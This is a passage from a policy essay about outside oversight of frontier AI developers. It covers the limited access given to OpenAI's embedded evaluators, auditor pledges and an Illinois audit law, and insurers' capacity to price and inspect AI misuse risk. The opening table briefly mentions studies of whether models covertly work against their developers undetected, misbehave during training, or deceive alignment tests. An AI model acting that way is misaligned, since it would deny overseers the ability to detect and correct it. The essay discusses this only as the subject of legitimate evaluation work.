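| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers working within OpenAI | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
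| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the model, its training records and its monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The subject of the first assessments is the biggest limit on their use for judging Astra's cyber rating. OpenAI says they focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. They may produce good evidence about whether a model would attack someone without instructions. But none of the four has the stated task of testing whether a criminal could get an exploit from the public version of Astra, and the private firms' unpublished work leaves that question open too.

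Critics have focused on access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

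EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said OpenAI narrowed the pilot. Nightingale's researchers think this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If that happens, the lack of a finding should count as missing evidence, not as a pass.

Some of the terms are better than critics suggest. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He welcomes all four assessors but thinks OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise.

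Under government pressure, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have common standards to audit against.

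The accord is voluntary, but a law passed in Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit can check whether a company has a sound process, but the company could release and retire several models between audits, so each release would still need its own tests. Auditors will also struggle where a company has promised very little. Stelling and colleagues found many commitments so vague that outsiders could not tell whether companies had kept them, and auditors would have the same difficulty unless companies publish pass marks.

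### Whether insurers could do the checking

Insurers seem well suited to this job because they would lose money by overrating a safeguard. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes an emerging market in which some large insurers exclude AI risks and others start to cover them. He now works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such cover, but he finished the research before he joined.

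Most insurers have not yet taken a position on AI losses. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 report for the research organisation RAND by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson. They divide insurers into three groups:

- Some exclude AI losses. Verisk and ISO, which supply standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions from January 2026 for injury and damage that generative AI causes. RAND doesn't know how many insurers have adopted them.
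- Others expressly cover certain losses. Munich Re insures developers and users of AI against problems such as poor performance and harmful content, and Coalition covers some AI-related security failures.
- The largest group has policies that neither cover nor exclude AI losses.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are relaxed about this silence because existing liability policies already cover AI losses without mentioning them. They predict that explicit cover will grow as cyber insurance did. RAND is more worried, because silence leaves room for a claim but makes a dispute more likely. Merck's insurance dispute over NotPetya, which took more than six years, supports RAND's view. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right that insurers will eventually pay for most ordinary AI losses, but an insurer that hasn't priced a risk it covers has no particular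 reason to inspect anyone's safeguards.

The insurer that pays may also have no influence over the developer. If a criminal uses Astra to attack a hospital, the hospital's cyber insurer pays the claim. That insurer can require better controls at the hospital but not at OpenAI, which isn't its client. An insurer would have a strong reason to examine Astra's safeguards only if it covered OpenAI's liability for such attacks and courts or lawmakers had made OpenAI liable. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness, and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI.

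Insurers would start with little relevant experience. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits in a database that RAND examined, 150 were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Of the 713 public incidents in a separate database, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. An underwriter would learn very little from claims like these about how well a classifier blocks exploits.

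Another obstacle is that claims could accumulate. RAND notes that one type of attack could work against many AI systems, so an insurer that covered several large developers could face claims from all of them at once.

A mutual insurer, which its policyholders own together, might do better. If the large AI developers had to share the cost of one another's disasters, each would have a reason to scrutinize its rivals' safeguards, and the technical skill to do so. They might also be tempted to be lenient with one another, and antitrust law could complicate the arrangement.

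For now, insurers could provide useful evidence even if they don't act as inspectors. They see claims from many victims and could record when investigators find signs that an attacker used AI. Those records could give a developer the independent list of attacks it needs to check its own count of misuse.

### Where the comparison with insurance breaks down

Even a well-informed liability insurer would care about different losses than the public does, because its policies cap what it pays out. Suppose a developer has $500 million of liability cover, and its model could contribute to two kinds of harm in a year.

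| Harm | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss to the public | Expected cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group of ordinary attacks | 10% | $100 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| A destructive worm | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million | $5 million |

A safeguard that halves the chance of the ordinary attacks saves the insurer $5 million a year, while one that halves the chance of the worm saves it $2.5 million. If the insurer gives credit in proportion to its own savings, it will reward the first safeguard twice as much. But halving the chance of the worm is worth $50 million to the public, ten times the $5 million from halving the chance of the ordinary attacks. A premium discount could therefore accurately reflect the insurer's savings and still encourage the developer to work on the wrong safeguard.

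Insurers can also exclude events they don't want to cover, as they have tried to do with war and are starting to do with AI. A hospital can improve its defences against attackers who use a released model, but it can't opt out of being a target, and nobody pays it a premium for bearing the additional risk.

When insurers get an estimate wrong, they can raise the price or drop the client at the next renewal. Developers and governments can respond faster by tightening a model's safeguards or withdrawing it, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. But that protects only against future attacks through the developer's own service.

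Insurers' methods for estimating loss still work when the public carries the risk, but the limit on acceptable risk has to be stricter in one respect. An insurer can accept a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion event if its share is $500 million and it holds enough capital to pay. Whoever approves a model's release accepts the other $9.5 billion on behalf of people who never agreed to the risk. The approver should therefore state how large a loss in a single year would be too much, even if the average yearly loss is acceptable.
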